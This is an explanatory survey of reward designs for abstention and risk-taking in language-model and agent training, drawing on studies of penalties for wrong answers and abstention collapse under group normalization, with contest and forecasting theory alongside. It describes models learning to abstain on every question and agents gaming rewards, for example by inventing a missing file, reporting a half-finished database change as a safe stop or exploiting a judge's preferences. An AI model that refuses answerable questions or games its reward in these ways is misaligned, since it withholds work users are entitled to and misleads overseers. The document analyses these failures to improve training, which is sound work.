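In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call training with such penalties Reinforced Hesitation. They trained copies of a small Qwen model to work out which of five to seven islanders are liars in logic puzzles where each islander either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

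The results on difficult problems from the MATH benchmark were less clear-cut but followed the same pattern. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. A penalty of 1 nearly halved wrong answers, to 6.25%, and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point.

An abstention also signals that the question needs another attempt, which a wrong answer does not. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the penalty-1 model retry a puzzle each time it abstained, up to 64 tries, its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Passing the question to a less cautious model also worked. The value of an abstention therefore depends partly on what the user can do next.

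Telling a trained model about the penalty is much less effective than training it with the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models tests of mathematics, medicine and science and told them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for each wrong answer. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and were wrong on more than 10%. Four models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

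Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards any answer over no answer. This explanation is plausible, but testing already trained models can't confirm it, because their training differed in many other ways.

### When models stop answering altogether

When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle, which earns a score of 0. The model they had trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 when they scored it with a penalty of 20. The harsher training penalty had therefore prevented the model from learning a better policy that it was capable of learning.

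Such a collapse can be hard to distinguish from reasonable caution. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | *d* | Two-billion-parameter model abstained | Four-billion-parameter model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
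| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

The first row matches the rule's prediction. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining at *d* = 0.25 is never better than guessing. In the last row, the smaller model's abstaining on every question may also be reasonable. Before training, it answered about 47% of the questions correctly, so it should have answered only if it could identify questions on which it was more than 65% likely to be right. It had some ability to do this, because at *d* = 0.5 it was right on about 71% of the questions it chose to answer. But that figure comes from only about 20 answers, on a test of about 100 questions.

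*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a ternary reward can lead to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain errors and abstentions but no correct answer. In these groups, the abstentions have the higher advantage, so the model abstains more. It then makes fewer attempts and is less likely to find correct answers. If it ends up always abstaining, every response gets the same reward and learning stops. In one experiment, with 64 questions per training batch, a model rapidly reached 100% abstention. Larger batches avoided that extreme, but accuracy still fell early in training.

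### Why the model doesn't recover

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical account of the collapse. It studies a model that chooses to answer with probability *q*. The average update to that choice includes the factor *q*(1 − *q*), as it does for the simple agent that chooses between a tie and a gamble, so a model that rarely answers learns very slowly.

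Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's pull toward the old behavior contains the same factor as the effect of the reward. Both fade as the model stops answering, so the penalty may not bring a silent model back to answering.

The proof requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. Abstaining must be an action that the model chooses during training. And the questions must share the parameters that control whether the model answers, closely enough that learning to abstain on hard questions also makes it answer easy ones less often. If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

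A developer who watched only the average reward could mistake this collapse for progress. The average is negative when the model starts out answering everything, and it rises toward zero as the model stops answering.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 questions it could reliably get right fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that penalties on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones.

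The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, a seven-billion-parameter model also stopped answering within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, but its median probability of answering then returned to 1.0. Both models had to begin each response with a marker for either answering or refusing, and Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering all of them would lose points. They did not test models that refuse in their own words.

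Other experiments fit the first condition fairly well. Mohamadi and colleagues' penalty-free puzzle model was right about 84% of the time and wrong about 16%. At that accuracy, answering everything would earn 0.68 points per puzzle with a penalty of 1, about 0.04 with a penalty of 5, −0.76 with a penalty of 10 and −2.36 with a penalty of 20. The models trained with penalties up to 5 learned to abstain selectively. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% before falling back to 10%, and with a penalty of 20 the model never recovered. (This is only a rough check, because the models were less accurate when training began.)

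A strict grader can have the same effect as a harsh penalty. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to judge answers. When they used a simple matching rule instead, the model they trained gave almost no correct answers, got 3.6% of the questions wrong and abstained on the rest. The rule probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which would make answering score worse on average than abstaining.

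### How group normalization changes the threshold

GRPO can also replace the designer's penalty with a different one. Suppose a model has nearly stopped answering, and a group of eight responses contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer has a reward of 1 if it is correct and −*L* if it is wrong. Dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the reward's sign, so the answer's advantage is √7 (about 2.65) if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the value of *L*.

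The model therefore learns as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1. Under the designed penalty of 4.5, it should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but an effective penalty of 1 lowers that threshold to 50%. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average under the designed rule, but its average advantage after normalization is about +1.06, so training encourages it.

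This happens only while answers are rare. When they are common, training again pushes the model in the direction the penalty was designed to produce. Che and colleagues show that, on questions the model has a 50% to 82% chance of getting right, the two effects balance when the share of responses that give an answer is on the order of one divided by the group size, which is the number of responses the developer generates for each question. How often the model answers these questions then depends on the group size, which is unrelated to how harmful an error is.

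Che and colleagues confirmed the effect in tests that trained only a four-parameter decision rule on top of a fixed language model. Removing the division by the standard deviation keeps the threshold from changing, but the model can still stop answering. Wei and colleagues' ternary reward already has a penalty of 1, so normalization leaves its threshold at 50%. This is one reason Che and colleagues see no conflict between their proof and the success of TruthRL. They add that in TruthRL, answering every training question may not have lost points on average.

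### Matching the reward to the difficulty of the question

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, uses each group of responses to judge whether the model can answer the question. If any response in the group is correct, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none are correct, an abstention gets +1. To keep the model from defaulting to abstention early in training, half of the training questions use a binary reward in the first stage, and all of them use the new reward in the second.

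The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The score in the last column counts an abstention as half a correct answer, as the ternary reward does.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at *d* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 0.417 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 0.563 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 0.617 |
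| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 0.630 |

KARL recovers some of the correct answers lost under the ternary reward, but it also produces more errors. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ternary reward produced 83% abstentions and 11.9% correct answers, while KARL produced 49.5% abstentions and 26.3% correct answers. Gao and colleagues consider the ternary model too cautious, and KARL scores far higher on their reliability measure. But if an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the ternary model scores 0.534 and KARL 0.511. KARL scores higher only if an abstention is worth less than about 0.43 of a correct answer.

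The order of training matters too. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining. It never started again in the second stage, even though abstentions then earned a reward, because it no longer produced any for the algorithm to reinforce. Jha and colleagues had the same problem on open-ended mathematics with a model that almost never abstained to begin with. It began to abstain only after they trained it on examples of "I don't know".

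*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a gentler adjustment. It keeps the ternary reward, calculates the advantages as usual and then adds 1 − 2*p* to each abstention's advantage, where *p* is the share of the group's attempts that were correct. In the earlier group, two of the seven attempts were correct, so the abstention's advantage would rise by 0.43, from 0.44 to 0.87. If six of the seven had been correct, the adjustment would have been −0.71.

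The adjustment is zero when half of the attempts are correct, so it makes the model learn the 50% threshold faster without moving it. In groups with no correct answers, it adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining, which would seem to make the abstention trap worse. Pan and colleagues did not see a collapse with the adjustment at full strength, but performance did collapse at 30% strength. They attribute that collapse to unstable training.

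TIAR's benefits were modest. It scored higher than the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, about as many as expected if the two methods were equally good, and average accuracy was nearly the same. Pan and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could explain the difference.

### Reporting confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model always answers and also reports its confidence *c*, between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, and the system shows an answer only if the reported confidence is above it. With a penalty of 4.5 for errors, the threshold would be 0.82. The developer can also set a stricter threshold for medical questions than for trivia without retraining the model.

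The reward for reporting confidence *c* is the Brier score, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if wrong. A model that is right with probability *p* earns the most on average by reporting *c* = *p*. The model always answers, so it can't avoid being scored by abstaining.

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can do well by being predictably wrong. A model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports that honestly averages 0.76, but it could get 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers, and prove that it must be worth more than 1 point to ensure that higher accuracy always raises the average reward.

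*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model abstained on about 99% of mathematics questions after training with the Brier score, up from 3%. Training with a logarithmic score had the same effect, but a variant of that score left abstentions below 1%. If abstaining counts as a wrong answer, a model that abstains and reports zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score, which would explain the result.

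With the extra reward for correct answers, Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model went from showing 47% of its answers to showing about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, a separate formula calculated the model's confidence from its internal state, and models may be worse at stating their confidence in words. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a model that stated its confidence, and models trained with penalties scored better whenever errors were penalized.

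*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model to abstain with training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. The experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked for 65% or 85% confidence. On trivia questions, the selector showed 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence showed 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Training the model to abstain gave no clear improvement, though those runs used only 504 questions.

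The selector did not transfer well. Terven and colleagues trained and adjusted it on trivia, then applied it unchanged to questions from a different source. It still beat the simple filter, but it scored worse than a system that never answered. Deciding at deployment whether to answer avoids the collapse during training, but it works only as well as the confidence estimates for the questions users ask.

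### Agents that should stop and report a problem

Many language models now work as agents on long tasks, such as writing and testing software. Kalai and colleagues point out that pass rates, like accuracy, treat an abstention as a failure. A coding agent that finds an important file missing can stop and report it, or invent a replacement and carry on. If its reward depends only on whether the final tests pass, stopping earns nothing, so the agent should carry on even with a 10% chance of success. A designer who values an honest report at half a finished task loses 0.4 of a task on average each time the agent carries on at those odds.

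The experiments on abstention support this prediction only indirectly, because their models answered one question at a time. An agent that doesn't report an obstacle may not have noticed it, or may be following an instruction to finish no matter what, so its behavior alone can't show that the reward was responsible. A direct test would train two copies of the same agent on tasks that are sometimes impossible and give only one of them credit for reporting the obstacle.

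Credit for stopping at an obstacle would also be harder to award than credit for "I don't know", because the grader would have to check that the obstacle was real. Otherwise, the agent could earn easy rewards by giving up on difficult tasks. An agent that never stops during training, like Jha and colleagues' model on mathematics, would never discover that stopping earns a reward.

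## Reward designs that give safe outcomes a value

The most direct way to give an agent a reason to stop is to base its reward on what each outcome is worth to its owner. Suppose a completed task is worth 100, a safe stop 0 and a failure −400. Then *d* = 400/500 = 0.8, and the agent should go ahead only if its chance of success is above 80%. The designer doesn't have to calculate *d*, because using 100, 0 and −400 as the rewards has the same effect.

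### When the estimated cost is wrong

Designers rarely know exactly how large a loss a failure causes. The table shows how much a wrong estimate of that loss matters for an agent that judges its chances of success perfectly. In every row, the actual loss is 400, and all chances of success from 0% to 100% are equally common.

| Estimated cost of failure | Chance of success required | Average value per task |
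|---|---|---|
| Same as a safe stop (win-only) | Above 0% | −150 |
| 100 | 50% | −12.5 |
| 400 (correct) | 80% | 10 |
| 1,600 | 94% | 5 |
| Unlimited | Never goes ahead | 0 |

An agent that estimates the loss from failure at a quarter of its true size loses 12.5 per task instead of gaining 10, while one whose estimate is four times too high still gains 5. Too much caution can forfeit at most the 10 that the agent could have earned. But when failures do little damage, too much caution is the worse error. If each failure lost only 25, an agent that never went ahead would give up 40 per task, while one with a win-only reward would give up 2.5.

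An agent that relies on the correct average loss from failure can still choose badly when the loss varies between tasks. Suppose failure loses 25 on half of the tasks and 775 on the other half, an average of 400. An agent that always requires an 80% chance of success is too cautious on the first half, where 20% is enough, and takes too much risk on the second, where it needs 89%. It gains 10 per task, compared with about 23 if it used the right cutoff for each half.

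The reward should reflect the stakes of each task, and the agent must be able to observe those stakes before it chooses how to act. The training algorithm must also preserve the differences in stakes between tasks, which group normalization doesn't always do.

This design has the most direct support of any here from experiments on learning agents, in which language models abstained more as developers raised the reward for abstaining. But those experiments mostly used one set of rewards for every question, so they provide little evidence about varying stakes. An agent can also exploit the middle reward if the grader can't distinguish a safe stop from an abandoned task. For example, a coding agent that left a database half converted and reported that it had stopped safely would receive 0 instead of −400.

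### A prize for finishing closest to a target

A contest organizer can discourage gambling without penalizing failure. Hvide proposed giving the prize to the contestant whose output is closest to a benchmark, *k*, rather than the one with the highest output. A gamble that produces output far above *k* then loses, just like one that fails.

When the highest output won, a contestant who averaged one unit less than their rival could raise their chance of winning from 24% to 46% by increasing their standard deviation from 1 to 10. In a new calculation where the output closest to *k* wins and the rival averages exactly *k*, the same increase lowers that contestant's chance from 36% to 6%.

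A little risk can still help someone whose average is far from *k*, because without it they would almost never land nearby. But if luck is normally distributed, adding risk never helps once a contestant's standard deviation is at least as large as the distance between their average output and *k*, because the extra spread then moves more results past the target than toward it. This holds whatever the rival does. If ordinary luck has a standard deviation of 1, the organizer can remove the reason to add risk by setting *k* no more than one unit above contestants' average output.

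This reduces effort slightly. With a prize of 1, an effort cost of *e*²/2 and *k* set at 1.24, each contestant puts in about 0.24 units of effort if both choose effort and risk at the same time, compared with 0.28 if the highest output won and neither could add risk.

The organizer needs a good estimate of normal output to choose *k*. If the benchmark is far too high, the closest output is nearly always the highest one, and contestants again have an incentive to gamble. If the benchmark is too low, they have no reason to do better. A salesperson who reaches the target early can also game the scheme by holding back orders until the next month.

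Rewarding the result closest to average is a poor choice when excellence matters. For example, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway would have gained little from a prize for the locomotive closest to average. No published study appears to have tested this design on learning agents.

### Penalizing last place

An organizer can also keep the prize for first place and add a penalty for last. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, shows that this lets the organizer control effort and risk separately.

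Suppose twenty evenly matched salespeople compete for a $1,000 bonus, and their results are normally distributed. If one of them doubles the standard deviation of their results, their chance of finishing first rises from 5% to about 19%, which adds about $136 to their expected bonus. Their chance of finishing last rises by the same amount, so a $1,000 penalty for last place would cancel the expected gain.

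Working harder makes first place more likely and last place less likely, so both the bonus and the penalty encourage effort. Doubling both to $2,000 strengthens the incentive to work without making risk more attractive. A penalty larger than the bonus would make the salespeople cautious, and a smaller one would leave some reason to gamble. A consolation payment for the worst performer would encourage risk by reducing the loss from a failed gamble.

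In *Carrots and Sticks*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2008) identify conditions under which punishing the lowest performers in a contest draws more effort than rewarding the highest, even when punishment is costly to the organizer. The conditions depend on how ability varies among the contestants.

To penalize last place, the organizer only has to know who came first and last. But if one contestant is sure to come last, nobody else risks the penalty, so a group could protect itself by entering a deliberately weak member. People may also refuse to enter a contest that can cost them money, which is not a problem when training a program. The evidence comes from people. In Andersson and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants bought less risk when the reward for second place was at least halfway between the rewards for last and first.

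### How many ranks to pay

In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) ask how an organizer should divide a fixed budget among the ranks. In their model, each contestant has a project whose value changes at random. Contestants see only their own project and decide when to stop and keep its current value. A project goes bankrupt if its value reaches zero.

When the winner takes everything, contestants keep gambling even if their projects lose value on average. In *Gambling in Risk-Taking Contests*, Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2021) ran a version of this contest with people and found excessive risk-taking in every condition they tested.

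Spreading the prize money over more ranks makes contestants stop sooner. The table applies Nutz and Zhang's formulas to ten contestants whose projects start at $100 and neither gain nor lose value on average.

| Who shares the prize equally | Average best result | Average fifth-best result |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | $526 | $22 |
| Top five | $198 | $117 |
| Top seven | $143 | $126 |

The average over all ten contestants is $100 in every row, so the prizes change only the spread of the results. Nutz and Zhang prove that an organizer who needs one outstanding result should pay only the winner, whether projects tend to gain or lose value.

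An organizer who cares about the fifth-best result should pay the top seven contestants. Contestants gamble most when they are near the prize cutoff. Paying seven probably helps because the contestant in fifth place is then safely above the cutoff and has less reason to gamble.

If projects tend to lose value, more equal prizes also raise the average result, because contestants spend less time on losing gambles. If projects tend to gain value, stopping early gives up some of the growth, and it is less clear which prizes give the best average result. The organizer therefore has to know both which results matter and which way projects tend to move. The model assumes that contestants can't see one another's projects, so they don't know what value they have to beat. Nutz and Zhang's results are mathematical, and they did not train any agents.

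Another option is to restrict the gambles themselves. In the 2022 version of their paper, Kim and colleagues show that a suitable "stop-loss" rule, which limits how much contestants can gamble away, lets the organizer obtain the maximum feasible effort. The organizer would have to observe the gambles to enforce this rule.

### Paying every rank when training language models

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, trained language models with a reward for every rank except last. The model writes several responses to the same request, and a second language model compares them in pairs to produce a ranking. With *N* responses, the reward is

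1 − rank/(*N* − 1),

where the best response has rank 0. In a group of eight, the rewards fall in equal steps of 1/7 from 1 to 0.

When rewards rise in equal steps from the lowest-ranked response to the highest, a response's average reward is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. If the model sometimes uses an approach whose quality is twice as variable as usual but no better on average, that approach still wins half its comparisons, so training doesn't favor it. If only the best of eight responses earned a reward, the approach would earn about twice as much as the others, because it would come first about 26% of the time instead of 12.5%.

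Zhang and colleagues chose rankings for a different reason. On open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, a language model acting as judge gives most good responses nearly the same score, so random variation can hide the real differences. They expected direct comparisons to be more reliable.

Judges compared each trained model's responses with reference responses from strong commercial models. On travel planning, the model trained with ArenaRL won 41.8% of these comparisons, while models trained with GRPO and a similar method called GSPO won 16.4% and 17.2%. On research tasks, the ArenaRL model produced a valid answer 99% of the time, compared with 17% and 21% for the other two.

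In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the judge examined reasoning and tool use as well as final answers in ArenaRL's responses, but only final answers in the GRPO and GSPO runs. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding by rank, and their main results don't measure risk-taking.

A model could also game this reward by learning which traits the judge ranks highly, such as length. Because ranks are relative, the best of eight dangerous responses still earns the full reward. Stopping to ask for help also has no fixed value, since its reward depends on how the judge ranks it against the other seven responses.

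### Adding a small reward for the margin

KataGo's reward keeps an absolute measure of the result. In addition to 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, the Go program receives a bonus of

*w* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*),

where *x* is the final margin, *x*₀ is the margin the program expects before it starts searching for a move, and *b* is the width of the board. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* gives the weight *w* as 0.5 at first and 0.4 after two days of training. At 0.5, the bonus stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so even the narrowest win is worth more than the narrowest loss.

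On a full-size board, an extra point near the expected margin adds about 0.017 to the value of a game. Turning a win into a loss lowers that value by about 2, so KataGo should give up less than one percentage point of win probability for an extra point. In the earlier choice between a certain win by half a point and a fight with a one-in-ten chance of winning by 30, the certain win has a value of 1 and the fight about −0.81, so KataGo takes the certain win.

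Leela Zero Score combined the two goals more crudely. Pasqualini and colleagues trained it on the margin alone, but a new version replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of their 400 games. Despite this selection by wins, the program still overreached in balanced games.

KataGo's bonus levels off at large margins, which keeps the program from chasing huge wins but also gives it little reason to avoid huge losses. If it expected an even game, losing by 100 points lowers the reward by only about 0.06 more than losing by 50. That suits Go, where a heavy defeat does no extra damage, but it wouldn't suit a drone that might crash into a crowd. The margin also has to be hard to fake. Go has an exact score, but an agent rewarded for the number of support tickets it closes could close them without solving the problems.

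### Ranking outcomes without numbers

Schmidt and colleagues don't have to choose a weight like KataGo's. The designer only ranks the outcomes from best to worst, for example a quick win, a slow win, a draw, a slow loss and a quick loss. An agent's reward is the share of recent training games that ended worse for whoever played its side, so the rewards change as the agents improve.

In their race between two chess kings, agents trained this way started slowly because early random games gave them little to compare against, but they reached strong play about as quickly as AlphaZero's method did. A reward with hand-chosen numbers also worked quickly. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that those numbers matched the ones they later used to judge the agents, and a designer often doesn't have knowledge that exact.

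The method still gives a draw a value, but the designer doesn't choose it. When draws are rare, a draw is worth roughly the share of games that the player's side loses. In the kings' race, the first player wins from two-thirds of the starting positions if both sides play perfectly. A draw is therefore worth about 1/3 to the first player and 2/3 to the second. The two values add up to 1, so the game stays zero-sum.

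This method can badly undervalue safe outcomes when failures are rare and severe. Suppose an agent has recently completed 90% of its tasks, stopped safely on 9% and crashed on 1%. A safe stop beats only the crashes, so its reward is 0.01, while a success earns 0.10 and a crash 0. The tie value is then 0.1, whether a crash does a few dollars' worth of damage or kills someone. As the agent learns to crash less often, the reward for stopping falls further. Schmidt and colleagues allow for bonuses when the ranking leaves out something important, but choosing a bonus requires the kind of judgment the method was meant to avoid.

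### Giving more weight to the worst results

A risk-averse objective gives bad results extra weight. It can't fix a win-only reward, but it can affect training when rewards are more varied.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that train by competing against themselves. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of winning against every rival, while another has a 90% chance against three-quarters of its rivals and no chance against the rest. Ordinary training favors the second, which averages 67.5%. Training on the average over each response's worst quarter of match-ups favors the first, because it scores 60% and the second scores 0.

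Horwitz and colleagues tested this on safety-related prompts. A response won only if a judge preferred it and a separate model rated it as safer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each risk-averse version changed the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts compared with ordinary training. The entropic versions weight bad results exponentially, and the others average over a fixed share of the worst match-ups.

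| Version | Random prompts | Safety conflicts with preference | Severe safety violations | Mild safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic, level 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| Entropic, level 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Entropic, level 5, other training algorithm | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| Worst quarter | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Worst eighth | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

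Only the first version improved in all four columns. On the worst eighth of random prompts, it won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training. But the test had 100 prompts, so the worst eighth was only 12 or 13 of them, and the margins of error were about as large as the difference.

Horwitz and colleagues say the method adds robustness without reducing average performance. The results are promising for random prompts, but four of the five versions did worse on mild safety violations, so the benefit depends heavily on choosing the right setting. A model could also learn to score well with the preference model without becoming safer. The objective guards against lost comparisons, which may not match the harm that users suffer.

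### Why an extra penalty can cause too much caution

Designers sometimes add a penalty for risk to a reward that already penalizes failure, which counts the same danger twice. If the reward for failure is −400 and the designer subtracts another 400, the required chance of success rises from 80% to 89%. Wang and Soatto suspected such double counting when their wargame agents became passive.

A penalty on variance causes a further problem, because it also penalizes unexpectedly good outcomes. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.02 times the reward's variance from its average. If the reward is 100 for success, 0 for not going ahead and −400 for failure, the agent now needs a 98% chance of success before it goes ahead.

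The same agent would turn down some opportunities that carry no danger. For example, a task might either succeed, for a reward of 100, or end in a safe stop worth 0. With a 40% chance of success, the average is 40 and the variance is 2,400, so the penalty is 48 and the total is −8. The agent would stop at once for a certain 0, even though trying could not make the result worse. It would refuse any such task with less than a 50% chance of success. A penalty that counts only results below the safe stop would avoid this mistake, though it could still count failure twice.

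Penalties can also make an agent stop trying before it has learned a task, as language models did when they abstained on every question.

### Honest forecasts in winner-take-all contests

Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, under which honest forecasts score best on average. But if only the top scorer wins a prize, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating, which is the equivalent of a gamble.

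Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which by their own estimate raises their chance of winning from 20% to 80%.

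Real contestants think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and what other entrants were likely to submit, then searched for the forecasts with the best chance of a top-five finish.

The best forecaster can have the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead may do better by moving toward the rivals' forecasts, and that adding more events doesn't always remove this incentive. Suppose one forecaster knows which outcome of each of 100 events has a 60% chance, while every rival reports 50%. If the informed forecaster reports 60% each time, they need at least 56 of the favored outcomes to happen to win outright. If they report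 55%, they need only 53. Hedging this way raises their chance of an outright win from about 82% to 94%, but lowers their average score.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without an element of chance can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. With *n* forecasters and one event, each forecaster wins with probability

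1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others).

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by reporting honestly, which maximizes their own average score. In the example with two forecasters, one believes the event is 80% likely. Based on that belief, their chance of winning is 50.5% if they report 80% and 49.4% if they report 95%.

The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. In a contest with 100 forecasters and one event, even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

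That can take many events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how many are enough. With 100 forecasters, it takes about 440,000 events to guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. If everyone were honest anyway, choosing the forecaster with the highest total score would need only about 1,500. The 2017 basketball contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 events.

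Frongillo and colleagues offer a compromise that needs fewer events. They use a standard learning algorithm to set each forecaster's chance of winning, so that a small change in a forecast can't change that chance by much. Forecasters might still gain by misreporting slightly, but never by exaggerating a lot. The number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it would if everyone were honest.

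The organizer has to be able to check every outcome and each entrant's identity. Each entry in Witkowski and colleagues' lottery starts with an equal chance of winning, so someone who joined 99 other forecasters under ten different names would start with about a 9% chance instead of 1%.

The guarantees of honesty are mathematical, and nobody appears to have tested these lotteries on learning agents. A developer might not need the lottery. Contests use one because forecasters can't share the single prize, but a training program can give every agent a reward equal to its winning probability. Each agent would then earn its own score minus the average of the others' scores, plus a constant, and would have the same incentive to be honest without a random draw.
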